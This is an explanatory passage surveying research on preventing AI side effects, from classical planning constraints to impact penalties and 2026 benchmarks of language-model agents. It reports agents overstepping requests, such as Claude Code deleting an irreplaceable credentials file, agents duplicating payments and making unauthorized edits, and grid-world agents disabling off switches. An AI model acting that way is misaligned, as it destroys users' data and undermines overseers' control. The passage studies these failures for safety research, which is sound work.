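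The planner cannot disavow the effect, because paper.tex exists in the initial state, and it cannot confront the effect, because the command deletes the file unconditionally. It can evade the violation by copying the file to tape before deleting it, which keeps "on tape or still a file" true at every step. Otherwise it must refuse to add the command to the plan. If deleting valuable files without a backup is the only way to free the space, the agent should refuse the user's order. If the deletion only carried a penalty, a large enough reward could outweigh it.

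#### Tidiness and the order of priority

A constraint that applies at every step is often too strong. An agent that may never uncompress a file cannot print a compressed one. Weld and Etzioni therefore added restore(C), which the agent need only satisfy at the end. If G is the user's goal, a plan of n actions satisfies it when, for every θ,

if W₀ ⊨ Cθ then (Wₙ ⊨ Cθ or G ⊨ ¬Cθ).

Under restore(compressed(f)), the agent can uncompress the file, print it and compress it again. The clause after "or" makes an exception for changes that the goal entails, such as an order to leave the file uncompressed. Safety constraints thus take priority over the user's goal, which takes priority over tidiness.

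The planner first finds a safe plan for the goal and then adds a clean-up goal for each mess the plan makes, abandoning any clean-up goal it cannot achieve. This is more lenient than the formula, which allows a mess only when the goal entails it, and it can miss a tidy solution. If two actions would each achieve the user's goal and the planner chooses the one whose mess nobody can clean up, it will not go back and try the other. Weld and Etzioni reported that this had not happened in the cases they investigated. They said one reason was that most actions in kitchens and software are reversible.

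#### What the planner has to assume

The method depends on strong assumptions, which Weld and Etzioni state explicitly. The agent must have complete and correct information about the initial state, and it must be the only cause of change. Its actions must be indivisible and have fully predictable effects. Each action's description must list every change the action makes, so there are no ramifications to derive.

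The planner needs a solution to the frame problem before it can check any constraint. It calculates each Wⱼ by applying the listed effects and assuming that everything else stays the same, then checks whether C is still true. If the description of an action that deletes a folder omitted the files inside, the planner would predict that they survive and approve the plan. This system uses inertia both as an assumption about what will happen and as an obligation on the agent, so a mistake in the assumption can lead the agent to violate the obligation.

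The formula compares states without recording who changed them, so the agent can be held responsible for every violation only if it is assumed to be the only cause of change. If a colleague deleted paper.tex while the softbot was busy elsewhere, the sentence C would become false although the softbot had done nothing wrong. In a shared office, an agent that took the formula literally would have to stop the colleague from deleting the file.

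Weld and Etzioni discuss such an agent, which they call vigilant, and suggest giving each constraint an argument that names whose actions it covers. They warn that the agent does not know other people's goals, so it might tidy up while somebody is still working. They conjecture that users would find a vigilant agent extremely annoying. They also warn that it might spend all its time checking for dangers and do no useful work.

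Another difficulty is deciding how much change to allow. They wrote that one has to break some eggs to make an omelette, and the question is how many. Requiring the agent to break as few as possible would bring back the exhaustive search through plans that they had set out to avoid.

### Forbidding whatever nobody has permitted

Weld and Etzioni's agent may do anything that no constraint forbids. A user who protects documents but forgets about photographs may lose the photographs. Similarly, an agent penalized only for breaking vases may short-circuit a socket. Later proposals reverse this default by listing what the agent may change.

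*Worrying about the Vase* (TurnTrout, 2018) proposed such a list under the name "whitelisting". The agent divides the world into objects and keeps a probability for each kind of thing an object might be. It might be 95% sure that the object ahead is a vase. When it knocks the vase over, most of that probability moves from "vase" to "shards". The agent receives a penalty proportional to the probability that moved, unless the change from vase to shards is on the whitelist. Designers could compile the list by showing the agent videos of acceptable changes. Each entry covers only one direction of change, so allowing the agent to turn shards into a vase does not allow it to break one.

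TurnTrout tested a learning agent with and without the whitelist in 100 randomly generated grid worlds, rewarding both versions only for reaching a goal square quickly. The agent without the whitelist broke more than 80 vases. At reasonable levels of sensor noise, the agent with the whitelist finished every level without a side effect. TurnTrout's argument that an incomplete whitelist makes the agent miss opportunities but does not make it unsafe holds only for changes the agent can represent. As TurnTrout points out, passing a strong magnet over a hard drive would incur no penalty, because the agent would still classify the drive as a hard drive.

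TurnTrout identified a further problem, which the post calls "clinginess". The penalty applies to any change not on the list, whoever causes it, so the agent also has a reason to stop people from changing things. It might even lock objects away in a protected state before starting its task. Weld and Etzioni set this difficulty aside by assuming that only the agent acts.

Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018), in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, made the prohibition absolute and gave the agent a way to have it lifted. They describe a state by its features, such as the position of each box and the cleanliness of each carpet, and sort the features into three sets:

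- Free features are ones the agent knows it may change.
- Locked features are ones it knows it must not change.
- Unknown features are ones nobody has told it about, and it must treat them as locked until the user answers a question about them.

The agent looks for the best policy that never enters a state where a locked or unknown feature differs from its initial value. Zhang and colleagues write this as a linear program, in which x(s, a) is the expected discounted number of times the agent takes action a in state s. The agent maximizes Σ x(s, a) r(s, a), subject to x(s, a) = 0 for every action a in every forbidden state s. Further constraints keep x consistent with the transition function.

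This rule is close to Reiter's frame default, except that the user's permission takes the place of evidence of a change. New information can withdraw a conclusion under Reiter's default and lift a prohibition under this rule.

The agent should not ask the user about everything, which the authors thought would be "unbearably tedious". In their example, a robot has to turn off a switch, and the quickest route crosses a clean carpet. Other routes go through a door or require moving boxes. The agent first plans as if it may change every unknown feature, and finds that it would dirty the carpet. It then plans again as if it must not change the carpet, and finds that it would move a box and open a door. It repeats this until it has listed every feature that some best policy would change. One box and one door are not on the list, so the agent has no reason to ask about them.

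If the agent may ask only one question, about at most k features, it chooses the question with the smallest worst-case regret. Suppose k = 1, the route over the carpet takes 4 steps, the route through the door takes 6, and a route that disturbs nothing takes 10. If the agent asks about the carpet, the worst case is that the carpet is locked and the door is free. It then takes 10 steps when asking about the door would have led to 6, a regret of 4. If it asks about the door, the worst case is that the door is locked and the carpet is free. It then takes 10 steps instead of 4, a regret of 6, so it should ask about the carpet.

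Zhang and colleagues also allow "revertible" features, such as a door that the agent may open if it closes it before the end. This is Weld and Etzioni's "restore" in the form of a permission. There may be no safe policy until the user gives some permission. In *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, the same researchers tried to find a safe policy, or prove that none exists, with as few questions to the user as possible. The 2018 rule still restricts states regardless of what causes them, so if a cat could dirty the carpet, the linear program would have to exclude every policy under which that might happen, however careful the robot was.

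*Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (2022) classifies the work of Zhang and colleagues as constraining an agent's actions, a separate category from minimizing deviations from a baseline. TurnTrout's proposal has elements of both, since it starts from a list of permissions but enforces the list with a penalty that a large reward could outweigh.

### Unrequested changes by language-model agents

Language-model agents now edit files, send email and spend money, but the requests they receive seldom list what to leave alone. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) catalogued 40 safety benchmarks for such agents in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* and found that the benchmarks concentrate on external risks, such as malicious instructions. Several tests published in 2026 instead check what an agent does beyond carrying out a harmless request.

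*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test, nearly the same as the softbot's case, in which agents had to tidy a folder of five files. Two were rubbish, two belonged to the project, and the fifth, .env.old, looked like a leftover but held the only copy of the passwords for a live system. A cautious agent would delete the rubbish and ask about the rest. In one run, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deleted all five. Weld and Etzioni's planner would have saved a copy or refused, if someone had written the constraint. The paper also cites real losses, including more than 1,200 records destroyed by an agent from the company Replit in 2025.

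Across 500 scenarios and about 7,500 runs, the wording of the request strongly affected how often agents overstepped. On matched scenarios, Claude Code never overstepped when the request included a paragraph stating what the agent was allowed to do. It overstepped in 17.1% of runs when Qu and colleagues removed that paragraph and changed nothing else. They warn test designers that an agent that reads the boundary in its instructions does not have to infer it. The result also means that these agents can often follow a written frame condition but are less reliable at supplying one themselves.

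The software around the model had a larger effect. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 1.1% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the product that ran it. The safest product was OpenHands, which stops to ask before continuing. *SNARE* (2026) found overstepping in 19.51% of 10,000 runs, but its method steers each agent towards the scenarios most likely to make it overstep, so that figure can't be taken as the rate in ordinary use.

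#### Comparing changes with permissions

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tests agents on 201 office tasks, each with a whitelist containing the changes the user authorized and a few bookkeeping changes. Any change the agent makes that is not on the whitelist is a violation. For example, an agent commits a violation if it cancels a whole series of meetings when the user asked it to cancel only one, even though the requested meeting is canceled.

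Eleven models made unauthorized changes in 15.2% of 2,211 runs. The rate was 12.8% among runs that reached the goal, but this overstates how often agents complete a task and also make an unauthorized change, because 45 of the tasks have ambiguous requests, such as an order to forward an email when two emails fit the description. These tasks have no goal conditions, so every run counts as a success, and any change the agent makes before asking counts as a violation. On the other 156 tasks, 4.1% of successful runs contained an unauthorized change. The models tested, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, are no longer the strongest available.

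The result also depends on how strict the permissions are. An agent that answers a customer's email about an outage and then adds a comment to the linked internal ticket fails the test, though some employers would welcome the comment. Three outside annotators judged a sample of changes and reached a clear majority on 78 of them, agreeing with the test on 72 of those. They were divided on other changes.

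#### Checking each step or only the end

The difference between dont-disturb and restore also matters when scoring agents. Many tests compare only the final state with the desired one, so an agent can delete a file and recreate it without losing marks. Such tests cannot protect anyone from actions whose effects matter immediately, such as sending a message that the recipient reads before the agent can delete it.

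*CAREFUL-Bench* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) found this weakness in the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a widely used ranking of how well models use software tools. The documentation for its 128 functions does not state which ones delete, send or pay, so Kovalenko and Redchych ran every function in the leaderboard's simulators and compared the state before and after, in effect compiling add and delete lists by experiment. They found 49 functions that change the state, and four annotators, two of them language models, identified the destructive ones. When unrequested destructive actions counted as failures, the leading model's score fell by 14.5 points.

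The leaderboard also penalizes models for asking questions. Its simulated user follows a fixed script and never answers, so a model that stops to check before deleting something fails that part of the task. The agent that Zhang and colleagues designed would therefore do badly on the leaderboard.

A test can count harm that the agent later repairs. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) counts a double charge even if the agent later refunds the customer. Duplicates arise because networks lose messages, so an agent that gets no answer to a payment request cannot tell whether the payment went through. When the payment had been completed but the answer was lost, the best models usually checked before trying again and almost never duplicated the payment. When the first request was still on its way, the check found no payment, and the same models duplicated the action in 56% of episodes.

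Li proves that no policy of checking and retrying can guarantee that the task is completed exactly once unless the delay has a known limit. Weld and Etzioni had assumed that every action has a predictable result. When this assumption fails, an agent can break the rule while trying to follow it. The service can remedy this if each request carries a unique key, which lets it recognize and ignore repeats. Offering such keys for every action cut the duplicate rate from 28% to 4%.

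#### How much else do programmers change?

In software, the rule to change "nothing else" is hard to apply even to people. Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, examined 7,660 successful code changes by 18 models. They undid each block of a change separately and reran the task's tests, counting the block as unneeded if the tests still passed. On SWE-bench Verified, a standard collection of programming tasks, about 11% of the agents' blocks were unneeded, compared with about 14% for the human developers who had solved the same tasks. Under a stricter check that also compared behaviour with the developers' solution, the developers had a smaller share of unneeded blocks than the agents.

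The agents did change more than twice as many lines as the developers, but most of the extra edits were new tests and documentation, which a reviewer may welcome. Other additions do harm. *Adversarial Review* (2026) describes a system in which several models criticize one another's work. One task asked only for a new option in a file-writing routine. A model working alone made the change in 24 lines and passed the tests. In the group, a reviewing model raised a question about reading files, the main agent rewrote the file-reading code as well, and the result failed the tests.

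#### Written rules and requests for permission

Developers have begun to write down which actions have side effects. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, lets the maker of a tool label it as read-only, destructive, or safe to repeat. Under the standard, these labels are advisory and don't stop an agent from using the tool. Kovalenko and Redchych added such labels to the leaderboard's documentation and measured no change in the behaviour of any of eight models.

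Instructions to ask first have more effect. In *Task Success Is Not Enough*, a rule requiring confirmation reduced unauthorized changes by 52% to 71% for three models, but it also lowered their goal completion rates by 13 to 17 percentage points. Without a firm rule, models seldom ask for permission. Kovalenko and Redchych ran 712 conversations that required a destructive action, with a simulated user who could answer, and no model completed more than six of them while getting confirmation for every such action. However, the user had requested those actions, so asking again would sometimes have been unnecessary.

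*Toward Bounding Coding-Agent Autonomy in Software Maintenance* (2026) applies the "modifies" clause to agents as a "Boundary Contract", which specifies the parts of a program that an agent may edit. The agent may discover while working that a correct repair requires a change outside the boundary. The contract could forbid the change, let the agent ask a person or another agent to extend the boundary, or let the agent extend the boundary itself and record why. Weld and Etzioni's planner would refuse to make the change, and Zhang and colleagues' agent would ask for permission. An agent that can extend its own boundary only has to give a reason, which it could easily find. In the example of the deleted passwords, the agent could have cited the user's request for a tidy folder.

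## Inertia as a cost: how penalties measure change

A prohibition stops an agent from making a change until somebody lifts it. An impact penalty lets the agent make the change but charges for it. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, put most of the proposals into one formula, which gives the agent's total reward in a state s:

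R(s) = R_spec(s) − λ · d(s, b)

- R_spec(s) is the reward that the designer specified, such as 1 for arriving at the door.
- b is the baseline, the state to compare with s. In the simplest proposals it is the state in which the agent started.
- d(s, b) is the deviation measure, a rule that turns the difference between the two states into a number.
- λ is a weight of 0 or more. It sets how much reward the agent loses for each unit of deviation.

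### What λ can and cannot do

The reward may be measured in boxes delivered and the deviation in vases broken, so λ has to serve as an exchange rate between them. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) loosely interpret λ as the designer's belief about how far the specified reward might be wrong. Lindner and colleagues add an interpretation from optimization theory, in which λ stands for a limit on deviation. The best policy under a given λ is also the best policy under some fixed limit, but the designer does not see that limit when choosing λ.

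The robot's trip to the door shows how much depends on the number. As before, the robot can take four steps through the vase or six around it, and γ is 0.9. Suppose that d counts changed fluents and that the robot pays once, on arrival. Getting to the door changes one fluent, the robot's position, and breaking the vase changes another. With a reward of 1 for arriving, the options are worth:

- straight line: 0.9⁴ × (1 − 2λ)
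- detour: 0.9⁶ × (1 − λ)
- standing still: 0

If λ is below about 0.16, the robot breaks the vase. Between 0.16 and 1 it takes the detour, and above 1 it never sets out. If λ stays at 0.5 but the reward for arriving rises from 1 to 10, the straight line is worth about 5.9 and the detour about 5.0, so the robot breaks the vase again even though nothing else has changed.

Any large enough reward outweighs a penalty, even a reward that has nothing to do with the vase. Reiter's frame default does not weigh change against reward. An effect statement about a fluent overrides the default for that fluent completely and without penalty. If there is no such statement, the default holds, however useful a change of colour would be.

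Krakovna and colleagues count this flexibility as an advantage. A constraint that the starting state must stay reachable would forbid making an omelette, however much someone wanted one. With a penalty, the large reward for an omelette outweighs the penalty for breaking eggs, but the small saving from walking through the vase does not outweigh the penalty for breaking it, so the designer doesn't have to specify that eggs may be broken. This works only if the rewards are in proportion to the value of what is damaged. A designer who cares about punctuality may well set the reward for reaching the door high enough to outweigh the penalty for breaking the vase.

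Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, tried to close this gap by capping the task reward but not the penalty. The cap should be low enough for the agent to get close to it without much difficulty, so that no large gain in reward remains to offset the penalty for a large impact.

Someone must still choose λ. A designer could start with a λ so high that the agent does nothing and lower it until the agent does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein thought this unsafe because the designer might lower λ a million times with no effect, then skip the safe range on the next step and land in the dangerous one. They also suspected that the safe range is sometimes empty. If people can tell that a powerful AI has acted at all, that knowledge may affect economic policy and the future of AI development, which is already a large impact.

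### Counting changed fluents

The deviation measure closest to the law of inertia counts the fluents that have changed. Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues developed this idea for STRIPS in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (2022). They remark that research on classical planning had largely overlooked incomplete goals. One reason may be that people write planning problems by hand for particular tasks, often without the symbols needed to represent a side effect.

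Let I be the set of fluents true at the start and G the set that the goal requires. A plan has a fluent side effect in either of two cases:

- A fluent is true at the end, was not true in I, and is not in G.
- A fluent was true in I and is false at the end.

A robot sent to the door causes at least one side effect, because "the robot is at the start" was true and no longer is. A fluent-preserving plan reaches the goal with as few fluent side effects as possible. Amodei and colleagues called penalizing distance from the initial state "very naive", because the agent would also resist changes made by others. Classical planning assumes that nobody else acts, so that objection does not apply here.

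Klassen and colleagues find such plans by rewriting the problem so that an ordinary planner can find them by minimizing cost. Once the goal is true, the plan performs a special "end" action, after which the robot can no longer act in the world. The plan must then include one of two bookkeeping actions for each fluent outside the goal. One has cost 0 and is allowed only if the fluent has its original value, and the other has cost 1 and is allowed only if the fluent has changed. The robot's real actions have cost 0, so the cost of a complete plan is the number of its side effects, and the planner will add any number of steps to avoid changing one fluent. Every complete plan must still reach the goal, so this method needs no λ.

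The researchers then asked whether fewer changes meant less trouble for others. In their wildlife domain, a robot truck drives to a factory and leaves oil on every square it touches. Animals cannot enter an oily square, and the truck can clean at most three squares. A beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon may want to wash in a fountain. An animal's goal counts as blocked if the animal could have achieved it before the truck carried out its plan but cannot afterwards.

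| Problem | Ordinary plan | Plan with fewest changes | Plan that protects goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife | 17 changes, 3 goals blocked | 13 changes, 3 goals blocked | 1 goal blocked |
| Floortile-a | 6 changes, 0 blocked | 2 changes, 1 blocked | 0 blocked |
| Floortile-c | 5 changes, 1 blocked | 1 change, 0 blocked | 0 blocked |
| Storage-c | 14 changes, 2 blocked | 10 changes, 0 blocked | 0 blocked |

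In the wildlife domain, cutting the changes from 17 to 13 did not help the animals. Cleaning any square lowers the count by the same amount, so the truck has no reason to prefer the squares that the animals need. In floortile-a, adapted from a standard planning benchmark, the plan with the fewest changes blocked a goal that the ordinary plan had left open. Minimizing changes did help in floortile-c and storage-c. In six of the eight other problems, no plan blocked any goal, and the remaining two were storage-c with irrelevant objects added. These results show that a plan with fewer changes can have side effects that are as bad or worse, but there are too few problems to show how often this happens.

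The last column comes from a planner that minimizes blocked goals directly. It did at least as well as the others on every problem, but it was given a list of the goals to protect. It was also slow. On the wildlife problem it took 38 seconds, compared with 20 seconds for finding the fewest changes and half a second for ordinary planning.

### The same world in different words

Counting changed fluents requires first deciding what the fluents are. Fodor objected that the law of inertia depends on which properties one counts. His objection uses an invented property, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A particle is a "fridgeon" at a given time if Fodor's refrigerator is switched on at that time, so flicking the switch changes a property of every particle in the universe. Fodor asked what principle excludes fridgeons when people say that most things stay the same.

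The encyclopedia compares this to Nelson Goodman's puzzle about learning from experience. Goodman's word "grue" applies to green things before a certain date and to blue things after it. Every green emerald examined before that date is also grue, so the evidence seems to support "all emeralds are grue" as well as "all emeralds are green", although the two statements imply different colors for emeralds after that date.

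Fridgeons are less of a problem for a logical default than for a penalty. A single axiom covers all of them: a particle is a fridgeon after an action if and only if the action switched the refrigerator on, or the particle was already a fridgeon and the action did not switch the refrigerator off. A program with that axiom correctly predicts what happens to every particle. Fodor objects to the reason for trusting the default where nobody has written an effect statement, and that reason does look weaker if changes are so common. Under a penalty on changed fluents, even perfect prediction does not help, because the robot foresees that switching the refrigerator on would cause an astronomical number of changes, each of them penalized, and so it leaves the refrigerator off.

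Ordinary descriptions cause the same trouble on a smaller scale. If the designer replaces "the vase is whole" with ten fluents, one for each part of the vase, the penalty for smashing it is ten times as large. If the designer instead records the robot's position as its distance from each of ten pieces of furniture, walking to the door changes ten fluents instead of one, although the robot moves as before. With position recorded this way, the straight line is worth 0.9⁴ × (1 − 11λ) and the detour 0.9⁶ × (1 − 10λ). The robot breaks the vase if λ is below about 0.066 and stands still if λ is above 0.1. Under the original description, the safe values ran from 0.16 to 1, so no value of λ is safe under both.

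A designer can change λ, but this scales every penalty by the same factor, so it cannot correct the penalty for breaking the vase relative to the penalty for walking. The designer could also avoid penalizing changes in fluents that follow from others, as the ten distances follow from the robot's position, but then someone has to decide which fluents are basic.

If no fluent records whether the vase is whole, a planner cannot predict the breakage and a penalty cannot count it. Klassen and colleagues list this among the limits of their method. Adding fluents for safety can slow planning. When the researchers tripled the number of objects in the storage problem by adding duplicates irrelevant to the task, the time to find the plan with the fewest changes rose from 7 seconds to more than 160.

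#### A billion variables

Armstrong and Levinstein hoped to avoid the problem of choosing a vocabulary by using a very large one. They suggested millions or billions of deliberately varied measurements, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the average night-time brightness at the South Pole, the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. The definitions need not be exact. They reasoned that an AI could not gain great power without disturbing at least some of these quantities.

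One penalty compares probabilities instead of counting changes. Let V be a complete list of values for all the variables, and let X be the event that someone switches the AI on. The penalty is the largest difference between P(V | X) and P(V | not X) over all possible lists V. It is small when switching the AI on barely changes the probability of any list.

This avoids multiplying the penalties, but it can understate a change. With a hundred independent variables, each as likely to be on as off, every complete list of their values has a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰. An AI that fixed one variable permanently at "on" would double the probability of half the lists and reduce the others to zero, but no probability would change by more than 2⁻¹⁰⁰, a negligible amount. Adding variables makes this formula less sensitive to a change in any one of them. Armstrong and Levinstein mention that softer versions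 of the maximum could also work, and a sum of the differences would register this change.

Armstrong and Levinstein also faced Goodman's puzzle. They wanted one AI to learn what "low impact" means in situations where a second AI is switched off, and then to apply the idea where the second AI is on. The rule "if the second AI is off, nothing happens, and if it is on, a nuclear war starts" fits every low-impact case with the second AI off. People see at once that the rule is artificial, but Armstrong and Levinstein found no easy way to exclude rules like it.

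#### Waste by the kilogram

A penalty can also fail when it measures a short, sensible list of quantities. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI system that controls a chemical plant and earns reward for its rate of production. Several reactions make the product, and each produces different waste. The designer adds a penalty on the mass of waste released, relative to a plant that is not running.

Suppose two reactions have equal production rates, but one releases two kilograms of oxygen for every kilogram of poison the other releases. The system chooses the reaction that releases poison because its waste weighs less. Changing λ does not help, because a high λ shuts the plant down and a lower one lets it run with whichever reaction produces the least waste by weight. A penalty on all change can also discourage improvements. If the system found a way to capture carbon dioxide at no cost while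 doing its other work, the penalty would be a reason not to use it.

A designer could fix this by giving poison a higher weight than oxygen. Klassen and colleagues allow such weights, for example a larger one for a fluent that records whether a vase is broken. But a designer who has to assign a weight to every substance must again list everything that matters, and the penalty was meant to make that list unnecessary.

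### Charging for lost abilities

Between 2018 and 2020, several researchers proposed measuring what an agent can still do after a change instead of measuring the change itself. Moving a vase to another table removes few of the agent's options, since the agent can move it back, while breaking it prevents every activity that needs the vase. A penalty on lost abilities might therefore be larger for breaking the vase than for moving it, without a rule specific to vases.

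The simplest such measure asks whether the agent can still return to the baseline. Define the reachability of state y from state x as

reach(x; y) = the largest expected value of γᴺ that any policy achieves,

where N is the number of steps the policy takes to get from x to y and γ is a discount factor. Nearby states have a reachability close to 1, and a state that the agent can never reach has a reachability of 0. If γ is exactly 1, distance does not matter, and reachability is the probability of ever arriving.

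One could then set the penalty to 1 − reach(s; b). Krakovna and colleagues show why this is too crude. Any irreversible step incurs the full penalty of 1, so an agent that has broken one vase can break ninety-nine more with no further penalty. They test this in a small grid world where a box blocks the way to the goal. The short route pushes the box down into a corner, where it is permanently stuck. A slightly longer route pushes it to the right. The agent could push it back from there, but would end up on the other side of it, so neither route lets the agent restore the starting state. Both routes therefore incur the same penalty, and the agent takes the short one.

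#### Relative reachability

Relative reachability, the measure they proposed in 2018, compares the reachability of every state instead of only one:

d(s, b) = (1/|S|) · Σₓ max(reach(b; x) − reach(s; x), 0)

The penalty is the average, over all |S| states x, of how far the reachability of x has fallen compared with the baseline. A rise counts as zero. Pushing the box into the corner makes unreachable every state in which the box is somewhere else, so it gets a larger penalty than pushing the box to the right.

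Suppose the robot can stand in one of three places, the vase can be whole or broken, and γ = 1. The robot can reach all six states while the vase is whole, but only the three with a broken vase after it breaks. The penalty is therefore 3/6, or 0.5, for breaking the vase and 0 for walking about.

Redundant fluents no longer affect the penalty. If ten fluents describe ten parts of the vase and all change together, there are still only six possible states, and the penalty is still 0.5. Fridgeons add no states either, because the refrigerator's switch determines whether each particle is a fridgeon. Anyone can flick the switch back, so using the refrigerator makes no state unreachable.

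The penalty still depends on the description in another way. If the designer now distinguishes ten spots where the whole vase can stand, but describes the broken vase as before, there are thirty states with a whole vase and three with a broken one. The penalty for breaking the vase is then 30/33, or about 0.91. It has almost doubled because the designer described the vase's position more finely. By the same arithmetic, destroying a cheap box that can stand on a hundred squares may carry a larger penalty than destroying a painting that always hangs on one wall.

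In experiments by Krakovna and colleagues, an agent with a relative reachability penalty took the longer, safe route past the box and scored close to the maximum. An agent penalized only for losing the ability to return to the baseline scored zero. The researchers tried eight penalty weights, from 0.1 to 300, and kept whichever gave the best results on a measure of true performance that the agent could not observe. This is a fair way to compare deviation measures, but a designer who could measure true performance could simply use that as the reward.

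The formula also takes a lot of computation, because it requires computing how reachable each state is from every other. A world with a thousand states has about a million such pairs. Krakovna and colleagues described the exact version as unworkable beyond small grid worlds.

#### Attainable utility preservation

Turner and colleagues replaced the states with goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation, uses a set of auxiliary reward functions R₁ to Rₙ that have nothing to do with the agent's task. For each one, let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most reward that the agent could expect under Rᵢ if it took action a in state s and then pursued Rᵢ as well as possible. Let ∅ be the no-op. The agent's reward is

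R(s, a) − λ · Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

The upper sum is the total change in what the agent could achieve, compared with doing nothing for one step. Dividing by the lower sum keeps the penalty from depending on the scale of the auxiliary rewards. Armstrong and Levinstein had already suggested checking an AI against a large set of utility functions. They compared the expected value of each function with the AI switched on and off, while Turner and colleagues compare how well the agent could maximize each one if it tried.

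Relative reachability is roughly the special case of attainable utility preservation with one auxiliary reward for each state, equal to 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere. Attainable utility preservation also differs by penalizing gains as well as losses. Turner and colleagues penalize gains to discourage agents from preventing their own shutdown. If doing nothing would lead to the agent being switched off, disabling its off switch makes it more able to pursue almost any goal, and a penalty on losses alone would not apply. Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalizing gains also discourages changes for the better.

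Each auxiliary reward in these experiments assigned a random number between 0 and 1 to every state of a small grid world. The standard setting used thirty of these rewards and a λ of 0.67, but five were enough in the world where the researchers varied the number. They argue that if achieving one goal had little to do with achieving another, they would have needed an enormous number of random rewards to find one that happened to discourage side effects. The success with five suggests that actions such as wedging a crate into a corner make most goals harder to achieve.

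Penalizing changes in the agent's ability to pursue other goals also limits how large λ can be. The episode ends when the agent reaches its goal square, after which it can achieve nothing under any auxiliary reward. The sum in the penalty's numerator then equals the sum in its denominator, so the penalty is exactly λ and reaching the goal is worth 1 − λ. As expected, no agent with λ above 1 finished its task.

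Turner and colleagues tested several agents in five grid worlds. The worlds tested whether the agent would:

- push a crate into a corner
- bump into a person
- disable its off switch
- rescue a vase and then put it back in danger
- block a moving pallet

An agent that planned ahead with attainable utility preservation got the best possible outcome in all five tests. Relative reachability did so in three, and an agent without a penalty in two. A version of attainable utility preservation that learned without a model of the world disabled the off switch, because the effect of that action appears only after a delay. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five tests too if it used their baseline and penalized gains, so the comparison is not evidence that measuring change by random goals is in itself better than measuring it by states.

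#### A larger world

These grid worlds had a few dozen states. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) used SafeLife, a game with billions of states. SafeLife builds on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. The agent earns reward for making or removing cells of one colour. The side-effect score measures how much the agent has disturbed green patterns that do not affect its reward.

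The agent first wandered at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress each view of the game into one number. That number served as the only auxiliary reward, although nobody had designed it to represent anything in particular.

The researchers compared three agents that used the same learning method. One had no penalty, one used attainable utility preservation, and one was penalized for every cell that differed from its initial value. This last penalty essentially counts changed fluents.

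- In the easiest building task, attainable utility preservation cut side effects to 28% of their level without a penalty. The counting penalty did about as well on side effects but earned less reward.
- In a building task with more green cells, the figure for attainable utility preservation was 63%, and in the removal task about 75%. The counting penalty caused fewer side effects than that in both, again with less reward.
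- In a building task where new cells kept appearing at random, attainable utility preservation cut side effects to 39% and earned 11% more reward than the agent without a penalty. The agent with the counting penalty wandered about and usually earned nothing.

So the plain count was competitive in environments that didn't change on their own. The scoring helped, since it measures side effects by changes to green cells. The plain count did worse on reward because it penalized every disturbance equally. Under attainable utility preservation, an agent incurred little penalty for moving a crate and putting it back later, while the counting penalty applied at every step that the crate was out of place.

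#### Future tasks

In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) gave a reason for measuring abilities. Side effects matter, they argued, because people may later want the agent to do something else in the same place. If the agent breaks the vase today, it cannot put flowers in it tomorrow.

One approach replaces the penalty with a bonus for remaining able to do an unknown next task. Each possible task i requires the agent to reach a particular state, and F(i) is the probability that task i comes next. The bonus is proportional to Σᵢ F(i) · Vᵢ. In a deterministic environment, Vᵢ is the discount factor γ raised to the number of steps task i would take from the agent's state or from the baseline state, whichever is larger.

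For example, suppose a task would take four steps from the baseline and γ is 0.9. If the agent's actions lengthen the task to six steps, its value falls from 0.66 to 0.53. If they shorten it to two, its value stays at 0.66, because the calculation uses the larger of the two step counts. The agent therefore gains nothing by making tasks easier than they would have been. If all tasks are equally likely and the environment is deterministic, this bonus gives the agent the same incentives as relative reachability.

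The experiments used the box world and versions of the puzzle game Sokoban, in which an agent collecting coins may push boxes into places where they can't be retrieved. An agent with a bonus only for being able to return to the start caused as many side effects as one with no bonus, with one per episode in the box world, two in a two-box puzzle and three in a three-box puzzle. The exact future-task bonus reduced the number to zero in the box world and the two-box puzzle, but computing it for the three-box puzzle exhausted the computer's memory. Estimating the bonus with a neural network was feasible in all three, and the agent averaged 0.22, 0.53 and 1.04 side effects, respectively.

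### Which abilities should count?

The agent that could only count on returning to the start had a single, poor auxiliary goal. Having many goals is safer, but someone still has to choose and weight them. Krakovna and colleagues treated every state as an equally likely task, so an object's weight depends on how many states the designer's description gives it, as with the vase in ten spots. They left better choices to later work and suggested learning F from human feedback.

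Random goals still depend on how the world is described, because they are random functions of some description. In SafeLife, Turner and colleagues also tried an auxiliary reward that was a random weighted sum of the points in a shrunken image of the game, with no learned compression. It cut side effects by 48% in the task with randomly appearing cells, so even an uninformative goal can protect something. It reduced them only slightly or not at all in the other three tasks. Using four or eight auxiliary rewards worked less well than using one, which surprised the researchers.

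The chemical plant is a harder case. Suppose its waste disperses in a river and nobody can recover it. Releasing oxygen and releasing poison then each make some states unreachable, and a measure that treats all states alike does not penalize the poison more for being harmful. An auxiliary goal of catching fish downstream would increase the penalty for the poison, but only if the designers included that goal. Lindner and colleagues conclude that designers can express which side effects are bad through their choice of auxiliary goals, but that they can make the same mistakes in this choice as in specifying the original reward.

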